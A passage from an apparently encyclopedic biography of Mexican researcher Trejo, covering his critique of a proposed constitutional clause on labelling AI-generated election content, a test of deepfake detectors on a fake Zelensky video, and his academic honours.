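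He seems to have misread one detail of the clause when he wrote that it made stations and platforms responsible for labelling. It gave that duty to the *emisor*, which normally means the sender of a message, and mentioned stations and platforms separately, so a party would most likely have had to label its own advertisement. His main objection still holds, because the stations would have had to find whatever the parties failed to label.

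In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Two years later a *Guardian* journalist and Siwei Lyu, a researcher at the University at Buffalo, ran the video through six detection programs. Three gave a probability above 90 per cent that it was fake, while the other three gave probabilities between 0.5 and 18.7 per cent. They tested only one video, and detectors may have improved since 2024, but the video was a crude fake that people had already exposed. A station manager who got such a split result a week before an election would have had little basis for deciding whether a video was real.

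Trejo was open to some regulation. He considered the government's concern about deceptive AI reasonable, and he supported labels that creators add when they make the content. He cited the European Union's AI law, which he said required labels only for deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that someone could mistake for genuine. In fact, the law also requires companies that build generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This is close to the labelling at the source that he preferred, so he could have used it to support his argument.

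His other proposals were penalties for serious abuses, especially defamation, and education in digital media and AI for all citizens, particularly those who work with AI systems. He also wanted politicians to notice what the technology could do for democracy, for example by helping to organise debates between candidates and citizens, summarising long documents or collecting people's opinions.

These measures are more practical than Sheinbaum's clause, but they would do little against a convincing fake in the last days of a campaign. A dishonest creator won't label it, a court will rule after the vote, and education takes years. Trejo accepted that it is generally impossible to stop such material from circulating. He was not very confident about education either, because he thought it hard to teach citizens to think critically in a public space so polarised and full of images and trivialities.

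Other writers shared some of his doubts. The next chapter of the same collection, *Reformar para dominar*, notes that members of Congress had already introduced dozens of bills on AI and questions whether the constitution is the right place for a rule about one use of AI.

### Position and honours

Trejo remains a researcher at the Institute for Social Research. In April 2024 the institute hosted Mexico's ninth national congress of social sciences, and he and Rodrigo Perera Ramos, of UNAM's Faculty of Political and Social Sciences, coordinated its section on digital technologies. They selected the papers for one of the twenty volumes that followed, *Tecnologías digitales, cultura, sociedad y política* (2025), and wrote its introduction. Five of its twenty papers deal with AI, including one on whether large language models are non-human conversation partners or instruments of control, and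 another on using ChatGPT to comment on students' writing. The other fifteen cover subjects such as illegal streaming, feminist activism on Facebook and state surveillance.

In its 2019 profile, the electoral institute credited him with a part in 135 publications besides his 20 books. It also mentioned several awards without naming them, presumably including the 1994 journalism prize and the Fundesco prize. UNAM gave him its National University Prize in 2023.

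According to the profile, SNI level III is the second-highest rank. He has since reached the highest, emeritus researcher. Romero Mireles (2024), in *La UNAM, fuente y origen de más de 50 investigadores nacionales eméritos*, lists him among the 157 people who received the title from the national science council in its 2023 round, more than fifty of them from UNAM. The council awards it for a researcher's whole body of work.
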